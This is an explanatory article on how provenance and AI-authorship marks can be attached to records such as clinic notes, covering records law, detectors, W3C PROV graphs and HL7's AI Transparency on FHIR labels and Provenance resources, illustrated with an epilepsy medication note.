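# Tracking which parts of authoritative records were written by AI systems

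## What it means to mark the AI-written parts of a record

An authoritative record is a document that people act on as true because of the institution or process behind it. Examples include signed clinic notes, police reports, court orders and encyclopedia articles, and AI systems now draft some of the text in each. An AI mark is any signal, visible or machine-readable, that a text or part of it came from an AI system. AI marks are one form of provenance, which is information about who or what produced a text, from which sources and through which steps.

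Records managers had a theory of trustworthy documents long before language models existed. Their international standard, ISO 15489, which Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1* (2017) adopts, lists four characteristics of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. *Electronic Records Management* (2009), in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, defines nearly the same terms for federal agencies. Under its definitions, a reliable record gives a full and accurate account of the facts it attests to, so that people can depend on it in later business. An authentic record is protected against unauthorized additions, deletions and alterations, and a record with integrity is complete and unaltered.

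None of these definitions depends on who composed the sentences. A typist or a dictation service could always do the writing, as long as someone with the right standing took responsibility for the result. For example, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the person responsible for providing or evaluating a hospital service to authenticate the entry in the patient's record, with a date and time.

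The US National Archives applied the same thinking to AI in August 2026. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), AI output becomes a federal record through use, for instance when officials rely on it in a decision or circulate it. If staff produce a final report with AI, the retention rules for final reports apply: "The fact that AI was used is secondary." Uncirculated preliminary drafts may not count as records. An agency may also destroy an intermediary record, one used to make a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency can therefore follow the guidance and still end up with a final report and no AI draft to compare it with. The memo covers only records management and sets no policy on AI governance or on disclosure in lawsuits.

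Courts have more reason to care how a note was drafted. US courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for records of a regularly conducted activity, which is how a clinic note can become evidence. The exception fails if the opposing side shows that the source of the information, or the method or circumstances of preparation, makes the record untrustworthy. Drafting by a language model is surely part of the method of preparation, so a lawyer challenging the note would want to know about it. A proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence would not help much here, since it concerns output that resembles expert opinion, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action on it for now.

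### A note with two sentences

Suppose a patient with epilepsy visits a clinic. An ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, produces this:

> Keppra one pump BID. Follow-up in three months.

Keppra is an anti-seizure drug and BID means twice a day. "One pump" is not an amount of Keppra that a pharmacist could dispense with any confidence. The clinician corrects it and signs:

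> Keppra 500 mg BID. Follow-up in three months.

The Keppra correction is an example of a medication edit from *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI drafts with finished notes at the University of California, Irvine. The follow-up sentence is an invented example of AI text that nobody edits.

Word-by-word labels on the signed note would attribute "Keppra", "BID" and the whole follow-up sentence to the scribe, and "500 mg" to the clinician. Sentence-by-sentence labels would be less accurate, because the Keppra line contains words from both and either label would misdescribe it. A single label on the whole note, such as "AI-assisted", would be true but useless to a pharmacist wondering about the dose.

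If an AI scribe's note says "come back in three months", the software may have transcribed the doctor's words, or it may have added a follow-up that nobody mentioned. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) separates several things that "AI-written" can mean: who supplied the ideas, who set the structure, who produced the words, who revised them, and how far the result depended on the help. Schnell writes a document's full history, which nobody sees, as Z and its finished text as X. Any label Y is the output of a rule that somebody chose, Y = g(Z). A dataset can therefore be labelled "human" and "AI" consistently, but by a rule that is irrelevant to what its user wants to know. For marks inside records, the most workable meaning is usually who produced the words.

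Readers have different reasons for wanting to know which parts of a record an AI wrote. The next doctor to read a medical note has to decide whether to rely on it. Guo and colleagues point out that a wrong detail in an otherwise plausible draft is hard for later readers to spot and can spread when someone copies the text forward. A judge may have to decide whether the note is evidence of what happened in the room. An encyclopedia article has no signature, so its readers depend on an editor having checked each sentence against its source. For a team training a model, unmarked AI text contaminates the data, because the new model learns from an older model's output as if people had written it.

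### Written by AI, wrong, or unchecked

"AI wrote this", "this is wrong" and "nobody checked this" are separate claims that people easily confuse. The AI wrote "one pump", which looks wrong, and someone clearly checked it, because it was removed. A human wrote "500 mg", which could also be wrong. Guo and colleagues did not verify whether the drafts or the corrections were clinically correct, and they had no audio of the visits. The AI wrote "Follow-up in three months", which may be right. The page doesn't show whether anyone checked it, because the text would be the same whether a clinician read it and agreed or never looked at it.

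Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, builds the separation into a labelling scheme. Each piece of text, from a whole document down to a paragraph, gets three scores. Form (F0 to F4) is how heavily a person or tool reworked an existing text, from spelling fixes to reordering the argument. Generation (G0 to G5) is how the text originated. Evaluation (E0 to E4) is how thoroughly anyone reviewed it. The follow-up sentence has the same Generation score whatever the clinician did, but its Evaluation score could be E0 (accepted without review) or E3 (full human review). An optional score covers traceability, which Xexéo warns against confusing with truth, since a text with complete logs can still contain errors. He also acknowledges that authors who cannot reliably tell neighboring levels apart will produce scores that look more precise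 than they are.

The clinician's signature makes that person answerable for the sentence but does not show that they read it. Readers may treat an AI mark as a warning that a passage is unreliable or unread. That could be a fair guess in a clinic where AI text gets little review, but it needs evidence beyond the mark itself.

### Four ways of knowing

The simplest way to mark AI-written text is with a declaration, which readers can rely on only as far as they trust the person or software that attached it. For example, the US Department of the Interior (2026) asks for a citation on official content that generative AI produced or significantly influenced. Declarations take little effort to add and can apply to anything from a whole report to a single word.

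Declarations also depend on the declarer's honesty and memory, and memory is worse than one might expect. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people thought up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each one. At each step they worked sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of naming the source of an idea correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written it up, and 86% lower when the idea was the person's own and the chatbot had helped with the sentence. (These are odds, so the drop in the share of correct answers is smaller.) Participants also overrated their own accuracy. Short exercises in an online study differ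 from clinic notes, but the mixed work that confused people most is the kind that went into the Keppra line. Software can avoid the memory problem by labelling its text as it drafts, but readers must then trust the software, and anyone with access to the file can delete the label.

A signed declaration guards against such tampering with two cryptographic tools, a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing "500 mg" to "600 mg" gives a completely different one, so anyone who has the original hash can compute the file's hash again and see whether the file has changed. A hash does not identify who made it, however, so a forger could alter the note and compute a new one. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key, which is kept secret, to produce a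 signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature fits the hash and that only the holder of the private key could have made it.

The clinic's software could sign the statement "an AI system drafted this note" together with a hash of the note, and a court could check years later that neither had changed. But as Schnell notes, a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. If the software had instead signed "a clinician typed every word", the signature would be equally valid.

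A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the AI system's word choices that a matching detector can find, so it needs no attached statement. It stays with the words when someone copies them. But the text must have enough words for a pattern to show, and the follow-up sentence has only four.

Finally, an edit history stores successive versions of a record, so anyone with access can reconstruct the changes. Guo and colleagues used a program that aligned each AI draft with the clinician's final version and listed every insertion, deletion and replacement. For the example note, the comparison would show only that "500 mg" replaced "one pump". This method is exact to the word and doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it works only if the system kept the AI draft and labelled it as the AI's. If the history begins when a person pastes in a finished paragraph, it shows who pasted the paragraph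 but not what produced it.

People who build test data for AI-text detectors record the writing process as it happens, which gives better results than reconstructing it later. In the *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026), the software puts tags around each sentence before a language model rewrites it, then reads off which characters came back from the model. The labels are exact, but they apply to whole sentences, so a word that the human chose and the model kept counts as AI. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes a more detailed record for writing with AI agents. For each request, the record includes the author's intent, the place in the text it concerned, and the text before and after. It keeps this detail because a plain "human" or "AI" label cannot describe a passage that was proofread, revised and rewritten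 in turn.

### Guessing from style

If nobody declared, signed, watermarked or stored anything, what remains is inference from the finished text. Schnell works out the limit of this for an ideal detector. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a human source or an AI source, and the detector knows exactly how probable each possible text is under both. Its best strategy is to pick the likelier source every time. The smallest average error it can then reach is

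$$R_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)\,]$$

where TV, the total variation, measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical, which leaves the detector tossing a coin, and 1 when no text can come from both. Plenty of doctors have surely typed "Follow-up in three months" themselves. No detector, however clever, can say for certain where this instance came from, because the information is not in the words. Longer passages can carry more evidence.

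Even a good detector's flags can be mostly wrong when AI text is rare. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags about 590, of which only 95, or 16%, are AI-written. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct. Someone checking old clinic notes would need to know roughly how common AI drafting was at that clinic to judge how likely a flag was to be correct.

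Real detectors can fall far short of the ideal one. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, all from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. The share wrongly flagged as AI ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. After professional human editing of the same manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's false alarm rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while MAGE's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Detectors can do far better on the kind of text they were built for. Schnell cites a set built for Graduate Record Examination essays that separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly. Detectors would need separate validation for clinic notes, police reports and court orders.

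Some newer detectors at least try to identify which parts of a text AI wrote. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) treats a whole-document verdict as too coarse for text where human and AI words alternate, and tries to attribute each token (a word or piece of a word) to one or the other. *MixDetect* (2026) likewise tries to locate and measure AI editing word by word. Both still produce only estimates, which are of little use for a phrase of four stock words.

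### What to ask of a mark

Every marking method has a unit of marking, the smallest piece of text that a mark can point to. The unit may be a whole document, a data field, a paragraph or a word. In the example note, only a word-level mark labels the dose correctly.

Marks also differ in who vouches for them, which could be the clinician, the company that sells the scribe, the hospital, or whoever runs a watermark detector. The vendor's software can record what it generated but not what the clinician thought of it, while the clinician knows what they thought of the text but not which parts the software generated.

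A mark is persistent if it is still present and correct after someone edits, copies or exports the text. A label can vanish when a doctor pastes last visit's note into today's. It can also survive but become false, such as when "AI-drafted" stays on a sentence the clinician has rewritten. Signatures tend to fail in a noticeable way. If the software signs the draft and the clinician then fixes the dose, the signature no longer matches, and somebody has to sign again.

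Marking a sentence as AI-written may lower a reader's trust in it even when it is correct. Whether text is marked may also matter to liability, since "one pump" left in a signed note would raise the question of whether the clinician, the clinic or the vendor is responsible. The presence or absence of a mark may affect what ends up in training data. A team that wanted only human writing would have to decide how to handle "Keppra 500 mg BID", in which two words came from the scribe and two from the clinician.

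## W3C PROV: describing who and what produced a text

PROV is a general vocabulary for recording how a thing came to exist and who was responsible for it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, released it nearly ten years before ChatGPT. According to the metadata organization Dublin Core, the PROV working group started in 2011 and published twelve documents on 30 April 2013, four of which became full W3C standards.

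The core of PROV is its data model, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), which is built from entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file, a painting or an idea. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Agents can be people, organizations or running software, so an ambient scribe fits the model without changes.

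W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) expresses the same model in OWL2, a language for defining web vocabularies. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) adds rules for checking that a set of PROV statements is consistent.

### The example note as a graph

In the epilepsy example, the scribe turned a recording of the visit into a draft, and the clinician then corrected the dose and signed. Written in PROV's text notation, the entities, activities and agents are:

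```
entity(audio)
entity(draft)
entity(note)
activity(drafting)
activity(editing)
agent(scribe, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(clinician, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
```

The draft and the signed note are separate entities because an entity's aspects have to stay fixed. Cheney and colleagues suggest this approach for documents whose authorship changes from version to version. The next statements describe the drafting:

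```
used(drafting, audio)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, scribe)
actedOnBehalfOf(scribe, clinician, drafting)
wasDerivedFrom(draft, audio)
```

An association gives an agent some responsibility for an activity. The `actedOnBehalfOf` line records delegation, meaning that the scribe worked for the clinician, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Whoever writes the graph could have named the clinic instead of the clinician. The choice matters because, under the PROV constraints, this line implies that the clinician was associated with the drafting as well as the editing.

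A derivation means that one entity influenced another. An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting would not normally count as derived from that paint.

Four statements cover the clinician's part:

```
used(editing, draft)
wasGeneratedBy(note, editing)
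wasAssociatedWith(editing, clinician)
wasDerivedFrom(note, draft, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

A revision is a derivation in which the new entity keeps substantial content from the old one.

A clinic could replace all sixteen statements with `wasAttributedTo(note, clinician)`. Attribution ascribes an entity to an agent without naming the activity that connects them. The statement would be valid PROV and true, since the clinician took part in producing the signed note, but it would omit the scribe.

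The clinic may also delete the draft. PROV has an invalidation relation for recording that an entity has ceased to exist, so the graph can still show that there was a draft. The draft's wording survives only if someone stored it, for instance in the graph itself, using the `prov:value` attribute.

### One entity per sentence

The sixteen statements show that a scribe drafted the note and a clinician revised it, but not which parts changed. For more detail, PROV can treat a document as a collection, which is an entity whose members are entities with histories of their own. Eleven more statements cover the two sentences:

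```
entity(dose1, [prov:value="Keppra one pump BID."])
entity(dose2, [prov:value="Keppra 500 mg BID."])
entity(followup, [prov:value="Follow-up in three months."])
wasGeneratedBy(dose1, drafting)
wasGeneratedBy(followup, drafting)
wasGeneratedBy(dose2, editing)
wasDerivedFrom(dose2, dose1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
hadMember(draft, dose1)
hadMember(draft, followup)
hadMember(note, dose2)
hadMember(note, followup)
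```

A reader can now trace the follow-up sentence to the scribe and see that it entered the signed note unaltered. The clinician produced the signed dose line by editing a line from the scribe. A team collecting human-written training data could discard the follow-up sentence and decide separately whether to keep the dose line. With the coarser graph, the team would have to keep or discard the whole note.

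The finer graph can also record whether the doctor mentioned a follow-up. The drafting used the recording and generated the sentence, but, as with the unused paint, that doesn't mean the sentence derives from the recording. If the scribe's software could match the sentence to a moment in the audio, it could add `wasDerivedFrom(followup, audio)`. PROV does not specify how to establish such a link. A missing link doesn't show that the sentence has no basis in the recording, because the software may not have recorded the link.

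Three more statements could record that the clinician checked the follow-up sentence: one for the checking activity, one for its use of the sentence and one for its association with the clinician. These statements would be a declaration, so they would be worthless if a system added them automatically whenever a clinician signed.

Each unchanged sentence costs four statements (the entity, its generation, and its membership in the draft and in the note). Each revised sentence costs seven. A note with *u* unchanged and *r* revised sentences therefore needs

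$$16 + 4u + 7r$$

statements. The example needs 27, and a 40-sentence note with ten revised sentences would need 206. Splitting the dose line into "Keppra", the dose and "BID" would bring the example to 34. At that level "500 mg" is no longer a revision, because it keeps nothing of "one pump".

Software can produce PROV statements in bulk. Wikidata, the free database of facts that supports Wikipedia, uses PROV in its machine-readable export to link each referenced claim to its references through `wasDerivedFrom`. These links identify the source of a claim, such as a census or a library catalogue, but don't record whether a person or an AI system wrote the claim.

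### What PROV leaves out

PROV has no standard way to attach a statement to a stretch of text. The `hadMember` relation takes no attributes, so nothing in the graph above shows that the dose line comes before the follow-up sentence. An attribute called `prov:location` can hold a position, but Moreau and Missier leave its format open. Their examples are a painting in the Louvre and a table cell at "(5,5)". One vendor might write "sentence 2" and another "characters 20 to 45", and neither vendor's software would be able to interpret the other's format. Character positions also change between versions. The follow-up sentence occupies characters 22 to 47 of the draft and 20 to 45 of the signed note, so no single position is right for an entity that belongs to both.

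PROV also has no scale for how much of the work the AI did. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the model does not specify "to what degree". A vendor could invent an attribute such as `aiShare="60%"`, but PROV gives no meaning to attributes outside its own vocabulary. Xexéo points out that it also has no categories to distinguish a spelling correction from a chatbot-generated passage.

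PROV statements don't come with a signature, unlike a C2PA manifest (a signed bundle of statements about a file's origin). PROV does allow a named set of statements, called a bundle, to be treated as an entity with its own provenance. A clinic can therefore attribute the whole graph to the scribe's vendor, but anyone with access to the file could write that attribution too. PROV's consistency rules catch contradictions, such as an activity using an entity that did not yet exist, but they don't help much with false statements, and applications are free to skip them. The rules check only the order of events that the relations imply, not clock times, so a signed note with an earlier timestamp than its draft could pass, although an application may flag the discrepancy.

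Finally, the graph does not travel with copied text. *PROV-AQ* (Klyne, Groth and colleagues, 2013) describes how a reader can find the PROV record for something on the web through a header the server sends with a page, a link in the page's HTML, or a reference in machine-readable data. A sentence that a doctor pastes from the last visit's note into today's has none of these. PROV has a quotation relation, which means that one entity repeats some or all of another, but the record system would have to detect the paste and write the statement. Systems that exchange structured data can send provenance alongside it, as hospitals can with the Provenance resource in FHIR, HL7's health-data standard.

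*PROV-AQ* is a W3C Note, which has less standing than a Recommendation such as *PROV-DM*. W3C's *Proposed response to PROV-AQ comments from James Anderson (updated)* explains that a standard for finding and querying provenance was not in the group's charter, and that there was much less experience of finding and querying provenance at web scale than of representing it. Klyne and colleagues warn that a provenance record may be wrong. They leave readers to judge it by, for example, the website that serves it or a separate digital signature.

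### Attempts to fill the gaps

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, August 2025) extends PROV to AI agents that carry out steps in automated workflows. It defines an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and each call to an AI model as an activity. The call uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. Souza and colleagues built this into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, which records the prompt and response as the program runs.

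Souza and colleagues tried it on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the print, a physics model explores possible control decisions, an analysis routine scores them, and GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so a single error can spread through the rest of the print. The evaluation consists of five example queries, such as retrieving the prompt and response behind a surprising decision at layer 2. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary and don't measure how complete or accurate the captured records are.

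A scribe that worked this way would preserve the AI draft. But PROV-AGENT follows data between tasks and doesn't mark spans of text, so it could not show which words of the draft remained after the clinician's edit.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what AI agents do, using PROV-DM as one of several starting points. It represents an agent's run as a graph and separates what influenced a result from what supports it. A PROV derivation records only influence. If the scribe misheard the dose, the recording influenced "one pump" without supporting it, a difference that would matter to a pharmacist. The survey includes no experiment of its own. Its authors rated existing systems and benchmarks themselves, with no independent second coder. None of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluates the complete chain of provenance. Few works report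 records that would reveal tampering, so the missing signature is apparently still a common problem more than ten years after PROV.

Xexéo's April 2026 proposal addresses the missing scale. The extended version scores Form, Generation and Evaluation, along with Intent (why the author used AI, from correcting language to developing ideas), Control (who directed the work) and Traceability (whether anyone could reconstruct it). The scores fit in a short string such as |F4|G4|E3|I4|C2|T3|, which could be stored as an attribute of a PROV entity, though Xexéo leaves the details of a PROV version to others.

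That string is Xexéo's rating of his own article as a whole, the only text on which he tried the scheme. Elsewhere in the article he rates its Traceability T2 instead of T3. This may be a slip, but clinicians rating hundreds of notes would surely be less consistent, and he calls for tests of whether different annotators agree. The scheme is also too coarse for the example note, because both sentences are in one paragraph and would get the same scores.

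*LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026) estimates the AI's share from the chat log instead of asking the author. An AI model reads the conversation, scores it on measures such as human direction, and assigns a label from A (minimal AI assistance) to D (mostly AI), or E if there is too little evidence. In a trial on conversations from 19 engineering students, 14 received the label C, "Human–AI co-produced", and none received D or E. The scale therefore did little to distinguish these conversations, although the students had agreed to have their chats audited and may have been unusually careful users. The method would be hard to apply to an ambient scribe, because the scribe records a conversation between the clinician and the patient rather than one with an AI.

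## HL7's guide for labelling AI content in medical records

HL7 is the standards organization that publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format that hospitals, insurers and patient apps use to exchange health data. FHIR divides a medical record into small structured units called resources. An Observation resource can hold a blood test result, a MedicationRequest can hold a prescription, and a Composition can hold a written note. Every resource is made up of named fields, called elements, including a `meta` element for information about the resource itself.

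PROV has no standard way to point to part of a document. FHIR's fixed field names make up for this, because a prescription's dose is in the same field in every FHIR system.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is an implementation guide, a set of rules for using FHIR for a particular purpose. It offers two ways to mark AI content. One is a label, the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), in a resource's `meta` field. The other is a Provenance resource, a separate entry that names the AI system and can list its inputs and the people who checked its output. Every resource that AI has influenced must carry the label, even if AI touched only one field, but the Provenance resource is optional.

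In August 2026, the group writing the guide was still debating whether to require the label. John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security work group, explained the case for it in a discussion reported in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026): "If you don't use the label, you're always probing for Provenance." The label is sent inside the resource, but a receiving system has to search separately for Provenance.

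Provenance is optional, so HL7 forbids receiving systems from treating its absence as evidence that AI wasn't involved. A missing label is supposed to be evidence that AI wasn't involved, but only if the sending system follows the guide, and very few do so far. An unlabelled note looks the same whether the sender found no AI involvement or never checked.

The label also covers much more than AI-written text. HL7's definition of AI includes any computer-based logic that might affect later users' confidence in the data, such as software that picks out medical terms in a note. If a doctor typed a prescription and such software turned it into coded data, the coded version would get an AIAST label even though every fact in it came from the doctor.

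### Labelling the example note

The signed epilepsy note could travel as a Composition with one section per sentence. With a label on the whole resource, it looks like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Composition",
  "id": "visit-note",
  "meta": { "security": [ { "code": "AIAST" } ] },
  "section": [
    { "id": "dose", "text": "Keppra 500 mg BID." },
    { "id": "followup", "text": "Follow-up in three months." }
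  ]
}
```

(This listing and the ones below are abridged. They omit some required fields and shorten the identifiers of codes and extensions.)

The label doesn't convey how much of the note AI produced, which parts, or whether a clinician reviewed them.

HL7 borrows a mechanism from an older guide on security labels to mark individual fields. A second code in `meta` alerts the receiving system that there are labels further down, and an extension attaches AIAST to the field itself:

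```
  "meta": { "security": [ { "code": "AIAST" },
                          { "code": "PROCESSINLINELABEL" } ] },
  "section": [
    { "id": "dose", "text": "Keppra 500 mg BID." },
    { "id": "followup",
      "extension": [ { "url": "extension-inline-sec-label",
                       "valueCoding": { "code": "AIAST" } } ],
      "text": "Follow-up in three months." }
  ]
```

HL7's own example is a diagnostic report in which only the conclusion and its code carry the label, so a reader can discard the AI's interpretation and keep the rest. (HL7 is not consistent about the name of the alerting code. The requirements page has PROCESSINLINE, while HL7's description of the diagnostic report has PROCESSINLINELABEL. Software that looks for one exact string could miss the other.)

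The listing above leaves the dose section unlabelled, which is probably wrong. A field needs the label if AI "produced or manipulated" it, and the scribe produced "Keppra" and "BID". If the dose section is labelled too, every section has a label, and the field labels add nothing to the label on the whole note.

### A phrase inside a field

The guide's smallest unit of labelling is a field, so a label on "Keppra" and "BID" must also cover "500 mg" if all three are in one piece of text. Many systems exchange notes as a DocumentReference, a resource that wraps a whole file. The note's text then sits in a single field, so one label has to cover the whole note.

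The problem goes away if the clinic also sends the dose as structured data. A MedicationRequest has separate fields for the drug, the amount and the timing:

| Field | Content | Source | AIAST label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `medicationCodeableConcept` | Keppra | Scribe | Yes |
| `dosageInstruction.doseAndRate.doseQuantity` | 500 mg | Clinician | No |
| `dosageInstruction.timing` | twice a day | Scribe | Yes |

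These labels are as exact as word-by-word marking because FHIR's designers had already split a prescription into the parts that matter to a pharmacist. Nobody has similarly divided the sentences in which a doctor describes a patient's seizures or explains a decision, and ambient scribes do most of their writing in those parts of a note.

Other FHIR projects link to specific stretches of text. Health Samurai describes Clinical Data Transformer, a tool from the company Coforix that extracts findings from a clinical note and links each one to the exact words it came from. These links identify the evidence for a finding but don't record who wrote the words. A similar extension could attribute characters 8 to 13 of the dose line to the clinician, but, as in PROV, the positions would shift with every edit. Sam Schifman, a contributor to the guide, said that links to source text belong on the Provenance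 resource, because putting them on the clinical data would add bulk that many recipients don't need.

### What a Provenance entry contains

HL7 designed FHIR's Provenance resource with W3C PROV in mind. The AI guide adds a profile, a set of extra rules for an existing type of resource. The table shows how the profile's main fields would apply to the example note and whether each is required in the January 2026 ballot version, HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance*.

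| Field | Required? | In the example | Closest match in PROV |
|---|---|---|---|
| `target` | Yes | The note, or one field of it | The generated entity |
| `occurred` | No | When the scribe wrote the draft | The activity's start and end times |
| `recorded` | Yes | When the software saved this entry | Roughly, the activity's end time |
| `reason` | Yes | AIAST | An attribute of the activity |
| `agent` (AI system) | Yes | The scribe | A software agent |
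| `agent` (person) | No | The clinician, as verifier | A person, with a role |
| `entity` (model card) | No | The vendor's description of its model | A used entity |
| `entity` (input prompt) | No | The scribe's instructions | A used entity |
| `entity` (source data) | No | The recording of the visit | A used entity |
| `signature` | No | The vendor's digital signature | None |

FHIR has no separate resource for activities. Each FHIR Provenance entry describes a single activity, so recording both `drafting` and `editing`, which were separate activities in one PROV graph, takes two entries. An entry can also include a digital signature.

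HL7 represents the AI system as a Device, a resource type that covers both software and physical equipment and can record a manufacturer, model number and version. A model card describes an AI model, including its intended use and training data. HL7 accepts model cards in the formats of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), but requires neither. The prompt entry can hold both the system's standing instructions and what the user typed. HL7 recommends protecting prompts because they may contain patient details.

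Each `entity` also has a role, which must be derivation, revision, quotation, source or removal. HL7 files model cards and prompts under derivation, the broadest option. A prompt influences the note, as a PROV derivation requires, but a model card usually only describes the model. HL7 notes that later versions of FHIR have a more suitable role called "instantiates", but the guide can't use it because it builds on the older release 4.

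### Author, verifier or informant

A Provenance entry for the example note, with the AI as author and the clinician as verifier, looks like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [ { "reference": "Composition/visit-note" } ],
  "occurredDateTime": "2026-11-20T10:05:00Z",
  "recorded": "2026-11-20T10:12:00Z",
  "reason": [ { "code": "AIAST" } ],
  "agent": [
    { "type": "author",   "who": "Device/scribe" },
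    { "type": "verifier", "who": "Practitioner/clinician" }
  ],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "source", "what": "DocumentReference/visit-audio" }
  ]
}
```

Unlike a label, the verifier entry lists a particular person as having checked the note. HL7 suggests that a reader might then examine the result less closely. But the guide doesn't define what someone has to do to count as a verifier, so a clinic's software could assign the role to whoever signs.

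The entry also slightly understates the clinician's role, since the clinician wrote the dose. A more accurate record would have one entry for the drafting, with the scribe as author, and another for the editing, with the clinician as author and the draft as an `entity` in the role of revision. Alternatively, an entry can point to a single field. HL7's example targets `Procedure.followUp.text`, which holds the follow-up instructions after an appendix removal.

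That example assigns the roles differently. Its title describes the text as AI-authored, but the data lists the human practitioner as the `author` and the AI as an `informant`. In the guide's example of an AI-generated lab result, the AI is the author and a human is the verifier. Another scenario in the guide has a "clinician-authored, AI-assisted report". Each could reasonably describe a different situation, but HL7 gives no rule for choosing between them. A lawyer who wanted to know who wrote "one pump" should therefore be careful about relying on the `author` field, which may reflect a software developer's choice of default.

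The ballot version had a simpler way to record a review. HL7 defined three experimental codes for labels. One, which would have suited the example note, meant that a clinician had reviewed and asserted content originally reported by an AI system. HL7 later removed all three, so a system that records only the mandatory label now has no standard way to show that anyone reviewed the text.

Provenance also lets a hospital trace notes written by a faulty model. Suppose a vendor discovers that one version of its scribe often turns "500 milligrams" into "one pump". If every note has a Provenance entry, the hospital can search for the Device that represents that version and get a list of notes to recheck. HL7 stresses that a note on the list isn't necessarily wrong. With labels alone, the hospital would have to recheck the output of every AI system it had used, because AIAST doesn't identify the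 model.

Even a full Provenance entry may not show which model introduced an error. An ambient scribe typically uses one model to turn speech into text and another to draft the note, and either could have caused "one pump". HL7 doesn't specify how to record a chain of models. Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the German company cognovis, told the August meeting that his team saves the transcript as a separate resource, with a dictation label and its own Provenance, before passing it to the next model. A reviewer could then check whether the error was already in the transcript.

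### When the text changes or moves

HL7 has no rule for when someone may remove a label. Suppose a clinician reads an AI's draft of a note, deletes it and writes the note again from scratch. The guide defines a resource label as meaning that AI produced or manipulated at least part of the resource, which would no longer be true. But the guide also requires a label on any resource that AI has influenced "in any way", and the draft may have influenced the clinician. Software developers will have to decide whether to keep the label in such cases.

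Never removing a label is the safer policy for a hospital that wants to catch every AI-influenced note, and it's easy to program. But a note with one AI phrase left, or none, then has the same label as an AI draft that nobody edited. Removing labels would require a rule for when a rewritten sentence no longer counts as the AI's, and the Keppra line shows how arbitrary that rule could be.

Provenance works better for edited records because its `target` can refer to a specific version of a resource. An entry stating that the scribe wrote version 1 remains correct after the clinician saves version 2. But a reader can see what changed only if the server has kept version 1. In the guide's scenario of an AI-assisted appointment, the clinic stores only the final report and discards the AI's preliminary analysis.

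When a doctor pastes a labelled sentence into the next visit's note, the label, like a PROV record, isn't copied with it. The new note would need its own label, but the guide leaves it to the system that creates a resource to determine whether AI was involved. A record system that doesn't track pasting would treat the sentence as text the doctor entered.

Exporting a record to PDF can also drop the label, which is in the `meta` field and appears on the page only if the exporting software prints it there. If a DocumentReference wraps the PDF, that resource can carry the label, but someone who downloads the file or receives it by email gets only the PDF.

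The guide does cover the opposite direction, in which an AI system reads a PDF and produces FHIR resources. Those resources get the AIAST label, and Provenance can point back to the PDF. But suppose the first hospital sends the example note as a PDF and the second hospital's AI extracts the dose. The second hospital's record is labelled because of the extraction, and it no longer shows that the scribe helped write the note. A reader could take the label to mean that all the AI involvement had been tracked.

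Two of HL7's older formats are still common in hospitals: CDA, which represents whole clinical documents, and v2, which carries messages such as lab results between systems. The guide doesn't yet support either. Conversion software could still carry the AIAST label across, because the code belongs to HL7's general vocabulary and isn't specific to FHIR. *Healthcare AI* (2024), a blog post about the security work group's preparations for AI, points out that v2, CDA and the DICOM format for medical images all have places for such codes. However, the guide doesn't require conversion software to keep the label, and it has no rules for converting a Provenance entry.

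The guide's approach depends on the original label being correct. HL7 describes labels as declarations by the system that produced the data and leaves the detection of AI text out of scope. If the scribe's software fails to label its output, the guide provides no way to detect the omission. Signatures are optional and would reveal only later tampering.

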